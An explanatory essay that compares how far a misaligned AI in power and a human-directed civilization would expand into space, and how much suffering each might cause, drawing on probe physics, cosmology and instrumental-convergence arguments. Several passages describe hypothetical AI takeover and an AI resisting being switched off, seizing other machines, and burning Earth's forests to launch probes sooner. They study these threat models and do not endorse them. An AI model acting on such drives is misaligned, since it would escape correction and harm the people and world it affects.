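# Space Expansion under Misaligned AI and under Human Control: Scale and Expected Suffering

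## The question and the quantities it depends on

Space expansion, often called space colonization, is the spread of a civilization or its machines from its home planet to other stars and galaxies. Nobody has observed it. People who think about the very long term care about it because almost all the matter and energy that anything from Earth could use lies beyond Earth. Whoever captured those resources could run vastly more computation than Earth supports. If some of that computation amounted to minds, the captured region could contain far more happiness, and far more suffering, than has existed on Earth.

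Two possible controllers of that region are an AI that has taken power from humanity and a civilization that humans still direct. Which of them would cause more suffering depends on how large each grows as well as on how it treats its minds. A future with half as much suffering per unit of computation as another, but ten times as much computation, contains five times as much suffering. The comparison therefore requires an estimate of how far each controller would expand and what it would build there.

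### The two controllers and the two moral views

A misaligned AI is an AI, or group of AIs, that holds decisive power and pursues goals its makers did not intend. Engineers also use the word for weak systems that misbehave, but this comparison concerns only AIs able to decide what happens to resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds the condition that no other group of humans controls the AIs. An AI that seizes a country on a general's orders therefore counts as human control, even if the general has bad intentions.

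The standard example of a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik 2011) argues that a generally intelligent one would not stop once it had filled the solar system with paperclips. It would have reason to do science, possibly with experiments on sentient creatures, and it would need large numbers of intelligent robots to run its mines and factories. Tomasik thinks some such AIs would cause much more suffering than an AI with humane goals, and others would cause less.

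The definition also covers cases in which humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, mentions a superintelligence that disempowers humanity but conserves the species, as humans have done with giant pandas. People would still live on Earth, but the AI would decide what happened to the galaxies.

In a human-directed civilization, humans, or successors and AI systems acting on human values, decide what to do with resources. The same Forethought paper describes one that could stay small, a "Common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live happily on Earth or beyond it as they choose, with minimal suffering among animals and non-biological beings. A government that converted whole galaxies into computers for happy simulated people would also fit the definition. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026)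 distinguishes the case of an AI that escapes human control yet faithfully pursues flawed human values, and lists larger-scale factory farming and more wild-animal suffering among its possible results. That future also counts as human-directed, even if it contains more suffering, because human values determine how resources are used.

On a suffering-focused view, reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness or other goods. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) illustrates one version with a choice between helping a million existing people who are in pain and bringing ten million new, happy people into existence. Someone with this view would help the million. An upside-focused view in practice puts most weight on bringing about very good futures. Classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, usually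 take this view because they expect a flourishing future to contain far more happiness than misery. They might change their priorities if they came to believe that most large futures are miserable.

An example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) shows how much the two views can differ. In it, a future contains 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. An upside-focused observer would call this future close to perfect, since only one being in ten billion is unhappy. Yet the unhappy beings outnumber the people alive today by more than a quadrillion to one.

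### The empty future

In the empty future, nothing from Earth spreads into space, and whatever is already there stays undisturbed. This would happen if, for example, a pandemic killed every human. The empty future is the zero point for comparing the other two.

An AI takeover, unlike a pandemic, leaves behind AI systems that can themselves spread through space. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, uses an asteroid to make the same contrast. An asteroid would leave a barely habitable planet, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably keep functioning, build their own civilization and perhaps colonize the cosmos. Barnett argues that this "catastrophe of replacement" would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive but not an astronomical one, so people should weigh it against the lives that faster AI progress could save.

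That last step works only if an AI civilization and a human one would be about equally good across all the space they filled. If they differ slightly per star, or if one takes many more stars, the total difference over a galaxy is again astronomical. Barnett also replies that delaying AI may not durably secure human control. This concerns what action today can achieve and doesn't settle how the two futures compare.

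Writers who focus on how good the future could be often don't need to distinguish AI takeover from extinction. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* treats the value of the future as the chance of "Surviving" multiplied by "Flourishing", the value of the future given survival. It counts anything that soon locks in a future of near-zero value as a failure to survive, so a dead Earth and a galaxy full of paperclip factories get roughly the same score. But the dead Earth would add nothing to a count of suffering, while the factories could add one of the largest amounts of any outcome compared here.

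The zero is an accounting convention, not an argument for extinction, because it leaves out the deaths of everyone alive and every good thing a future might contain. Tomasik expects colonization to add suffering, but he still advises compromise with people who want humanity to spread, in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering.

The universe might also not stay empty without expansion from Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that another species could evolve a technological civilization in the hundreds of millions of years Earth has left, and that extraterrestrials might colonize the region instead. Tomasik illustrates the second possibility with made-up numbers, assuming that colonization under human values causes half a unit of suffering and colonization by aliens causes one unit. Expansion from Earth then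 reduces total suffering if the chance that aliens would otherwise arrive exceeds 50%. But something without human values, such as a rogue AI, might control Earth's expansion instead. If that has a 50% chance of happening and also causes one unit, the expected suffering from Earth's expansion rises to 0.75 units, and the chance of aliens must exceed 75% for expansion to reduce suffering. Tomasik finds a probability that high hard to defend. Anyone who does accept it should count only the difference between the suffering under a given controller and the suffering under aliens, because aliens would otherwise take the same stars.

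### From wasted lives to multiplied suffering

The practice of multiplying by the size of the cosmos goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who originally used it to count good lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, to contain 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. That gives room for about 10³⁸ human minds (10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷), and so roughly that many lives lost for each century of delay in colonizing. For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, the paper also supposes that ten billion biological humans could live around each star, which gives 10²³. Both estimates assume the same number of stars, and they differ by a factor of 10¹⁵ because the colonizers use the stars differently.

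Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of never colonizing space should take priority over colonizing it sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a decade's delay matters little compared with that risk, and cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. The argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, meaning an undemanding one, because a civilization able to colonize a supercluster could surely provide tolerable conditions.

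Life on planets captures a tiny fraction of its stars' energy, and harnessing more would allow many times more intelligent computation. Tomasik argued that more computation would probably mean more suffering unless its "suffering density" were exceedingly low, even if compassionate people went into space to relieve the misery of alien wildlife. Tomasik estimated a probability of about 70% that colonization by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduced. This estimate is a personal judgement and does not take happiness into account.

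The reversed argument holds up under some moral views that weaken the original. Many people see no loss in a happy person never coming to exist, so Bostrom's 10³⁸ missing lives matter little to them, but few of them would be as unconcerned about creating 10³⁸ miserable people. Excluding possible people also changes the advice about speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the benefits of superintelligence.

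The term "suffering risk", or s-risk, followed Tomasik's essay, and the Center on Long-Term Risk credits Tomasik with essentially coining it. Sotala and Gloor use it only for outcomes in which severe suffering occurs on a cosmic scale and far exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. Tens of millions of galaxies may be within reach, so a future could meet that definition even if only a tiny fraction of its minds suffered. A misaligned AI and a human-directed civilization might both meet it, so ranking them requires comparing quantities.

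### The accounting identity

For either controller, the quantities combine as follows:

**Expected suffering = probability of expansion × resources captured × computing share × suffering density**

The probability of expansion is the chance that the controller spreads into space, given that it has gained power. Resources captured, or expansion scale, is the amount of matter and energy the controller takes if it spreads, counted in stars or galaxies. The computing share is the fraction of those resources that runs computation, rather than being stored, left untouched or made into inert objects such as paperclips. Suffering density is the average suffering per unit of computation, including computation that feels nothing. If one unit in a thousand belongs to a mind in pain and the rest feel nothing, the density is a thousandth of that mind's suffering per unit.

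Relating the number of stars to the density requires knowing how much computation one star's resources yield. Two controllers with equally advanced technology get the same yield, so it cancels in a comparison between them. The example below uses invented numbers and treats one star's worth of computation as one unit.

| Controller | Probability of expansion | Stars captured | Computing share | Suffering density | Expected suffering |
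|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 400 |
| Human-directed civilization | 0.5 | 400 | 0.5 | 3 | 300 |

The human-directed civilization produces three times as much suffering per unit of computation but still produces less in total. If it also took 1,000 stars, its total would rise to 750 and would be the larger of the two.

Multiplying the averages of the factors can give the wrong expected total when the factors are correlated. Suppose a misaligned AI always expands and uses everything for computing, but its goals are unknown. It is equally likely to take 1,000 stars at a density of 0.1 or 10 stars at a density of 10. Each case yields 100 units of suffering, so the expected total is 100. Multiplying the plain average of the stars (505) by the plain average of the densities (5.05) gives about 2,550, which is about 25 times too high. The identity holds exactly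 only when the average density weights each case by the computation it contains. An estimate of how bad "a typical misaligned AI" would be can therefore mislead if the AIs that spread furthest are not typical.

The identity also leaves out living animals on other planets, unless their nervous systems count as computation. Tomasik gives reason to expect this omission to be small, since making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years and digital minds don't need habitable planets.

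Each factor calls for different evidence. Physics limits the resources that can be captured, through the speed of probes and the expansion of space, and the limit is the same for any controller with the same technology and starting date. Within that limit, the amount captured depends on the controller's goals and rivals. For a misaligned AI, the evidence on whether and how far it would expand includes arguments about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including resources. It also includes experiments that test whether current AI systems stop once they have met a limited goal. For a human-directed civilization, the nearest equivalents are written proposals for the use of space and surveys of what people want. Models of competition are relevant to resources captured when several colonizers race for the same stars,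 since those who pause to be careful may end up with fewer. Astronomy provides independent evidence on the probability of expansion, because telescopes might detect signs of spreading AIs if civilizations elsewhere commonly produced them.

We have to infer the computing share from what a controller's goals would require it to build. A paperclip maximizer might leave most of its matter as paperclips, while a civilization devoted to simulated lives would use nearly all of its matter for computing. Suffering density is even harder to estimate, because nobody can measure suffering in a computer, let alone in one that does not exist yet, and the available figures are expert judgements.

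## Physical calculations of how much can be reached and computed

An estimate of the resources captured starts with how far probes could travel. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a detailed plan for intergalactic travel and calculates whether one solar system could send a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material, to every reachable galaxy. The paper is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, but the same engineering would work for probes sent from Earth by a misaligned AI or by humans.

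Nobody can yet build the technology that "Eternity in Six Hours" describes. The paper assumes that technology will eventually match anything nature does, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. Its main precedent is the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and still grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Automation on this scale requires capable AI, so a human-directed civilization that followed the plan would depend on AI to run its mines, factories and probes.

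### Power from Mercury

The plan begins with dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate mirrors and power stations orbiting the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre. That is about the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, and working mirrors could be much thinner.

Lifting all of Mercury into space would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, more than an hour of the Sun's entire output. Armstrong and Sandberg propose getting this energy from a feedback loop that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power goes into launching material off the planet, which takes nine megajoules per kilogram. Five years after launch, half of the material is in orbit as new collectors, which beam power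 back to the mines.

On these figures, the first square kilometre of collectors can lift about 33 kilograms of material per second, enough over five years to make roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors. Six rounds of growth at that rate cover the whole sphere. The paper's simulation finishes in 31 years and uses up most of the planet in the last four. Collectors a tenth as effective would need about nine rounds, so the result does not depend much on the exact efficiencies.

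The swarm powers fixed launchers, so the probes need no fuel to speed up. Armstrong and Sandberg favour coilguns, which use a long line of electromagnets to accelerate a probe without touching it. They assume that half of the electrical energy becomes the probe's kinetic energy.

### Probes that can stop

Slowing down is harder, because the probe must carry its own means of braking. The replicator, which lands and starts building, has to arrive intact. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it has a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, by analogy with seeds and bacteria. Their upper bound is 500 tons, taken from a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using very cautious assumptions.

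The relativistic rocket equation determines how much fuel the braking takes:

launch mass ÷ landed mass = exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)]

Here v is the speed the probe must lose, u is the rocket's effective exhaust speed and c is the speed of light. A fusion rocket with an exhaust speed of 8.4% of c needs about 450,000 kilograms at launch for every kilogram it brings to rest from 80% of c, so a probe carrying the 30-gram replicator would weigh nearly 14 tonnes. To stop the same replicator from 99% of c, the rocket would weigh over a billion tonnes. Only antimatter, which turns far more of its mass into energy, keeps the mass of the fastest probe low.

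Dust is the other hazard. At 99% of c, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, the most that Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe could survive. They leave the probe unshielded but give it a cross-section of only one square centimetre and send spares. On average, one probe arrives for every exp(dAρ) launched, where d is the distance, A the cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous specks per unit volume. For the farthest galaxies, that is about 31 launches. They assume 40 probes per galaxy at the highest speed and two at the lower speeds.

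After reaching a galaxy, a replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself and builds a new swarm. The swarm then launches a second wave to the other stars in that galaxy, which requires much lower speeds. Nearly every reachable star is therefore only two or three generations of machines from the Sun.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out three versions of the launch.

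| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Launch mass | Farthest galaxy reached (billion light-years) | Galaxies reached | Solar output used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of c | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of c | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of c | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The fusion version requires two probes for each of 762 million galaxies, or 1.52 billion probes. Each needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, so together they need 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The collectors capture a third of this and the launchers pass on half of what is captured, which gives the probes about 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts. At that rate, supplying the energy takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours. A civilization could also spread the launches over centuries and use only a very small fraction of its power. With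 the 500-ton replicator, the fusion version takes 11,400 years.

The fastest version reaches 36 times as many galaxies as the slowest but needs less than five times the energy, because antimatter probes are so light. This low energy requirement depends on the calculation in effect assuming that antimatter can be made at 50% efficiency, far above what any existing accelerator achieves.

### How much of the plan is guesswork

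Armstrong and Sandberg considered their figures for dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable, and Muehlhauser later questioned Sandberg about both in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*. Sandberg explained that halving a rocket's efficiency squares the ratio of launch mass to landed mass. If the fusion rocket's exhaust were half as fast, the 14-tonne probe would weigh about six million tonnes at launch, and launching would take nearly 300 years of sunlight instead of six hours, which is still short by cosmic standards. For the much heavier 500-ton replicator, however, Sandberg estimated that a fusion reactor 45% less efficient would stretch the launch to a billion years. A probe might avoid the problem by braking with a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field drags against the thin gas around a galaxy. Such a sail might stop a probe from 99% of c in about two centuries.

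Nobody has measured how many large dust grains drift between galaxies. The number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous grains, so ten times as many grains would raise the number of probes for each of the farthest galaxies from 31 to more than 700 trillion. The 2013 paper said that leaving the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies bound to the Milky Way by gravity, would then become hard. This seems too pessimistic by the paper's own formula. As Sandberg told Muehlhauser, a single unshielded probe would travel 3.9 billion light-years on average at the assumed density, so the local supercluster would stay within reach even if the dust were 36 times denser. Inside the Milky Way's disk, where dust can be millions of times denser, the safe distance falls to a few thousand light-years. Probes would need shields there, or launch sites outside the disk.

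Durability is harder to quantify. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a payload inert enough to survive a trip between stars could also survive the longer trip between galaxies. However, a probe bound for a distant galaxy cannot stay entirely inert. Its builders see the target as it was billions of years ago, and the probe arrives billions of years after launch, so it has to find its destination, steer towards it and brake. This requires sensors and a power source that still work after billions of years, and Sandberg listed long-lasting power among the problems that need more study. The energy budget has a large margin, but no engineering test comes close to the required lifetime.

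### Why the expansion of space sets a limit

Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, a slow probe can never reach some galaxies that a fast one could. Without expansion, it would reach the same galaxies, only later. *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), by the philosopher Toby Ord, calculates how this limits a civilization that wants to spread. It uses comoving distance, which measures how far apart galaxies are today and ignores later expansion.

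In the standard model of cosmology, distances eventually grow exponentially, as e^(Ht), doubling every 12 billion years. Light that travels a distance c·dt during a short interval at time t then covers only c·e^(−Ht)·dt when measured at today's scale. Over all future time, these distances add up to a finite total of c/H, or about 17 billion light-years. The exact limit for a signal leaving now is slightly lower, at 16.5 billion light-years, because the expansion has not yet settled into its final rate. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon, and Ord calls the region inside it the affectable universe. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

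This is about five times the count in Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest case, because Ord counts galaxies out to the limit light could reach and uses a newer survey that found about twice as many galaxies per unit of volume. The number of stars is less certain, and Ord gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³. The top of that range would require an average of five trillion stars per galaxy, about twenty times as many as in the Milky Way, so the bottom seems safer.

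A probe that holds a constant fraction of light speed can travel that fraction of the 16.5 billion light-years that light can reach. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, a probe at 10% of light speed can reach only a thousandth of the matter. Going from 50% to 99% should therefore multiply the number of reachable galaxies by about 8, but Armstrong and Sandberg get 36 because their probes coast, and coasting probes lose momentum as space expands. By the time cosmic distances have doubled, a probe launched at 50% of light speed has slowed to about 28%, while one launched at 99% has slowed only to 96%. Slow probes could recover much of the difference by stopping at galaxies along the way to speed up again.

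Cosmic expansion limits how many galaxies can ever be reached only if it keeps accelerating, because otherwise no event horizon forms (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025). Dark energy causes the acceleration, and Ord classifies the possibilities by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard model, w is exactly −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies can ever be reached. If w is above −1/3, this limit disappears, though decaying matter and the borders of other civilizations might still keep any one civilization's share finite. If w is below −1, the expansion of space would eventually tear apart even atoms.

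Recent measurements have put the standard value in doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, has found signs that dark energy changes over time. A review, *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), reports a significance of up to 4.2 sigma, but notes that the choice of supernova data can weaken it considerably. Physicists usually require five sigma for a discovery. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, found between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma, depending on the supernova sample and the model. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) found weaker evidence, with a p-value bound of 0.087, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The next DESI release, due in 2027, may help settle whether dark energy changes.

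*Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that some of the new data hint at a remote possibility that the universe will one day collapse. If dark energy fades, the figure of 20 billion galaxies could be far too low, or there could be much less time to use them.

### What waiting costs

Every year the affectable universe loses a shell one light-year thick. The share of its volume lost is three times the fractional change in radius, or 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. This amounts to about three galaxies a year.

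Waiting 1,000 years therefore puts about 3,000 galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 million (0.00002%). Waiting 1 million years puts about 3 million out of reach, or one part in 5,000 (0.02%). These proportions hold at almost any probe speed. The table compares them with the effects of slower probes and of stopping early. Its baseline is an immediate launch at 99% of light speed. It combines figures from Ord, from Armstrong and Sandberg, and from a later inventory of reachable matter, *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017).

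| Departure from the baseline | Share of the baseline still captured |
|---|---|
| Wait 1,000 years | 99.99998% |
| Wait 1 million years | 99.98% |
| Wait 1 billion years | about 80% |
| Launch at 80% of light speed | 18% |
| Launch at 50% of light speed | 3% |
| Stop 326 million light-years from Earth | 0.0015% |
| Stay in the Local Group | about a millionth of 1%, or less |

Probe speed affects reach much more than launch date does. Ord's equations imply that launching at 50% instead of 99% of light speed would reduce reach as much as a delay of roughly 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed. Because reach grows with the cube of speed, a million years of research would make up for the delay if it made probes just 0.006% faster.

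A civilization that paused for a million years to deliberate would lose almost none of what it could physically reach, though it might lose a great deal to a rival that did not pause. So in an empty universe, a human-directed civilization would end up practically the same size as an AI-directed one, even if it started expanding a few thousand years later.

Stopping early has the largest effect in the table. A civilization that filled everything within 326 million light-years would hold tens of thousands of galaxies, but only about one part in 70,000 of what the fastest probes could reach.

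### From stars to computation

A star like the Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime, which is its present output multiplied by 10 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues treat the total as proportional to mass, so the average star, with about half the Sun's mass, yields about half as much.

Starlight carries off less than 0.1% of a star's mass, and other methods could release more energy. Matter spiralling into a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light, so feeding the Sun into one would yield about 85 times as much energy as letting it shine. Even at light speed, reaching half of the affectable galaxies takes 30 billion years and reaching 99% takes 100 billion, but most of the energy in their matter will still be there because their stars will have radiated so little of it.

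Stars make up less than 1% of the reachable mass. Most of the rest is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, and thin gas between the galaxies, which may be too spread out to collect.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum price for computing with this energy. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

E = kT ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills space today, it is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Sun's lifetime output could therefore pay for about 5 × 10⁶⁶ erasures at most, and 10²¹ average stars for about 2 × 10⁸⁷. To come close, a computer would have to shed its heat at about 3 kelvin, which for the Sun's full output would take a radiator several tenths of a light-year in radius.

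Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information. A reversible computer, which can run each step backwards, does not need to erase its intermediate results. It must still use at least that much energy when it corrects errors or clears memory for reuse.

The figures in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* imply 10²⁵ minds running at once around each star. Over 10 billion years, that makes 10³³ century-long lives per star, or 10⁵⁴ across 10²¹ stars. The computer in this estimate uses over 100,000 times the minimum energy physically required per operation at room temperature.

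In later work, Bostrom estimated that 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars could support about 10⁵⁸ digital lives or about 10³⁵ biological ones. The digital figure follows if 10²⁰ stars power computers that erase one bit per operation and use the minimum energy needed to do so at room temperature. Bostrom's earlier and later estimates per star differ by a factor of 100,000, entirely because they assume different computer efficiencies.

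### Waiting for a colder universe

The Landauer minimum falls with temperature, so a civilization might get more computation from the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg and colleagues proposed that advanced civilizations would gather resources and then wait. The background radiation cools as space expands, but after about 1.4 trillion years the temperature would level off near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the event horizon gives off a faint radiation that never fades.

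Erasing a bit would then take 10³⁰ times less energy than it does today. Converting the Earth's mass to energy could then power more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe could now.

Computing near the lowest temperature would be extremely slow, because a computer the size of a supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat of one erased bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider about 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic. The cosmic background reaches that temperature in some 270 billion years, and waiting until then would still increase the computation possible per unit of energy about 270 million-fold. A controller that held 15 galaxies and waited that long could then do as much computing as one that captured all 4.13 billion galaxies and used their energy immediately. If this argument is right, the number of stars captured is a poor guide to the amount of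 computation unless we also know how long the controller would wait.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that there is no need to wait for the universe to cool. They built a simple model of the argument for waiting, after checking with Sandberg that they had summarized it fairly. In the model, a computer fills a memory tape with random bits and uses a store of energy to erase them. The store cannot absorb any of the disorder, so all of the disorder must go into the background radiation as heat. Erasing N bits then takes NkT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the background, so the same store can erase more bits when the background is colder.

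The weak point is where the disorder is stored. Real matter can absorb disorder, because most of it is far from equilibrium. If a civilization has a hot body and a cold one, an engine running between them can power the erasures and put the disorder into the colder body until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase this way depends only on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the sky, so it can erase as many bits today as in a trillion years.

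Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting helps in one situation. Once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has let it all come to a single temperature, the only temperature difference it can still exploit is between that matter and the cooling sky. Using this difference a little at a time wastes nearly all of it, while using it once at the end allows a number of erasures proportional to 1/T. A civilization can compute earlier without losing this gain as long as the waste heat stays in matter it controls, but it loses part of the gain if it radiates the heat into open space today. Bennett and colleagues also doubt that the gain would survive in a more realistic model of the expanding universe.

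The reply removes the main reason to postpone computing, but a controller that lets its heat escape could still get much less computation from each star than one that stores it. When comparing two futures, the yield per star therefore cancels out only if both controllers have similar technology and handle their heat with similar care.

The reply also strengthens the case for expansion. If order is the scarce resource, every body not yet in equilibrium is worth having. Even cold, inert matter would be useful, because a civilization could build containers from it to trap background radiation as another place to put disorder.

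### One ceiling for both controllers

A misaligned AI and a human-directed civilization would be limited by the same event horizon, rocket equation and minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If both launched from Earth within a few thousand years of each other with the same technology, the regions they could reach would differ by less than one part in a million. Any large difference in scale must come from how fast their probes fly, when they leave or what the controllers choose to do.

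Of these, timing is the least likely to make a large difference, because only delays approaching a billion years remove a substantial share of what can be reached. Speed could make a difference of a factor of 36, the gap between Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest and fastest designs. But a civilization able to build antimatter rockets has little reason to keep using fission, so a lasting gap in speed would probably reflect a choice.

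One such choice is whether to send living people. A 30-gram replicator cannot carry them, and Ord expects journeys of millions of years to be especially hard for flesh-and-blood humans. Sending living crews would require far heavier ships, which would probably be slower. A human-directed civilization would match an AI's reach only if it let machines go first and build a place for people to live.

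A probe that goes more than halfway to the edge of the affectable universe can never send a message home, so nobody on Earth will learn whether what it builds there follows its original instructions. A government that refused to found colonies it could never hear from would have to stop at about 8.2 billion light-years. Since volume depends on the cube of distance, it would give up seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies, far more than it would lose by taking ten million years to decide.

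## Arguments about whether a misaligned AI would expand

A misaligned AI that could reach billions of galaxies would still need a reason to go there. Nobody can observe a misaligned AI with decisive power, so the case that it would expand rests on reasoning about its goals. Most of that reasoning builds on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents would seek many of the same means whatever their final goals (the things they pursue for their own sake).

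### From goals to galaxies

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro introduced the argument with the example of a chess-playing robot. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. The robot's goal includes nothing about harming people, but it can't win games if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it win, so it also has a reason to take over other machines.

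Omohundro expects such consistency because of a theorem from economics that an agent whose choices don't fit any single ranking of outcomes can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel. An AI that can redesign itself could look for all its flaws in advance and remove them, not just the ones competitors happen to find and exploit.

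Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extends the argument to space. Most resources are there, so an agent that can use more of them has a reason to explore and to arrive first, because it can then use the resources for longer and keep others out. Spreading copies of itself over many places would protect it against local damage. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects an agent to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

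Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, adds the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't count on a very intelligent AI to see that a galaxy of paperclips is pointless. Applied to space, the whole argument has four premises:

1. The AI chooses its actions by how well they serve its final goal.
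2. More matter and energy would serve that goal better, if only slightly.
3. Nearly all the matter and energy within reach lies beyond Earth.
4. By the AI's own standards, taking those resources costs less than they are worth.

An AI that meets all four conditions will expand until the benefit of another star no longer justifies the resources needed to reach it. The third premise is true. Self-replication supports the fourth, because the AI has to supply the resources for only one successful probe, as Bostrom points out, and that probe's descendants gather their own. When expansion takes so little of what the AI has, even a tiny benefit satisfies the second premise. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, suggests that almost any goal would benefit from the chance to build supercomputers and learn more.

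Expansion could also begin by accident, even if the AI's goal doesn't mention space. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, by the physicist S. Jay Olson (2015), describes a self-improving AI that someone switches on with too few safeguards and a primitive goal such as "maximize performance". In this scenario, the AI finds no reason to stop at the edge of its planet, solar system or galaxy.

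For people who focus on suffering, the things an AI builds to achieve its goal matter more than the goal. An AI with a fairly random goal probably wouldn't value minds for their own sake. But if it were indifferent to suffering, it would create suffering minds whenever they helped even slightly with its goal, for example inside simulations of evolution.

### Doubts about the premises

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that people who fear AI takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his argument that the wish to dominate comes from natural selection and that being smart is different from wanting something. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But instrumental convergence doesn't require a wish to dominate. A chess robot, for example, would take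 over computers only because they help it win.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the second premise. Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random from all possible desires. Gallow finds that the agent would be biased towards some choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires, but sees no reason to think it more likely than not to acquire resources. Roughly, its desires are as likely to favour an untouched Andromeda as one filled with machines.

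One reply is that Gallow's models leave out the kind of choice that matters, in which an agent first puts itself in a better position and then pursues its goal. Another is that developers don't pick goals at random but train AIs to finish tasks, most of which are easier with more resources. The second reply makes the argument depend on how AIs are trained, so the conclusion holds only for the goals that training is likely to produce.

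The orthogonality thesis also allows for AIs that would not expand beyond the solar system. An AI could value unspoiled nature, have a goal limited to the solar system, or treat every use of resources as bad, and developers might plausibly build in such goals. The fourth premise would be false for these AIs, but they would have to be very common to reduce the expected scale of expansion much. If half of all misaligned AIs never left Earth and the other half took everything within reach, the expected scale would still be half the maximum. It would fall to a thousandth of the maximum only if 999 out of 1,000 misaligned AIs stayed on Earth.

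### Open-ended goals and goals that can be satisfied

The clearest case is an AI that values every additional paperclip as much as the last. It would expand as far and as fast as physically possible. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a rough figure, recalled from memory, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to it in a day. If that let the AI launch its probes ten days sooner, then at Ord's rate of three galaxies lost per year it would save about a twelfth of a galaxy, or billions of stars. That would give the AI a reason to burn the forests, even though a human government would hardly notice the difference.

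Bostrom argues in his book that even an AI whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips would keep acting after making them, because it could always become a little more certain that there are ten. If the AI is 99.9999% sure and its goal gives no weight to saving resources, any further check that might reduce the remaining doubt is better than stopping.

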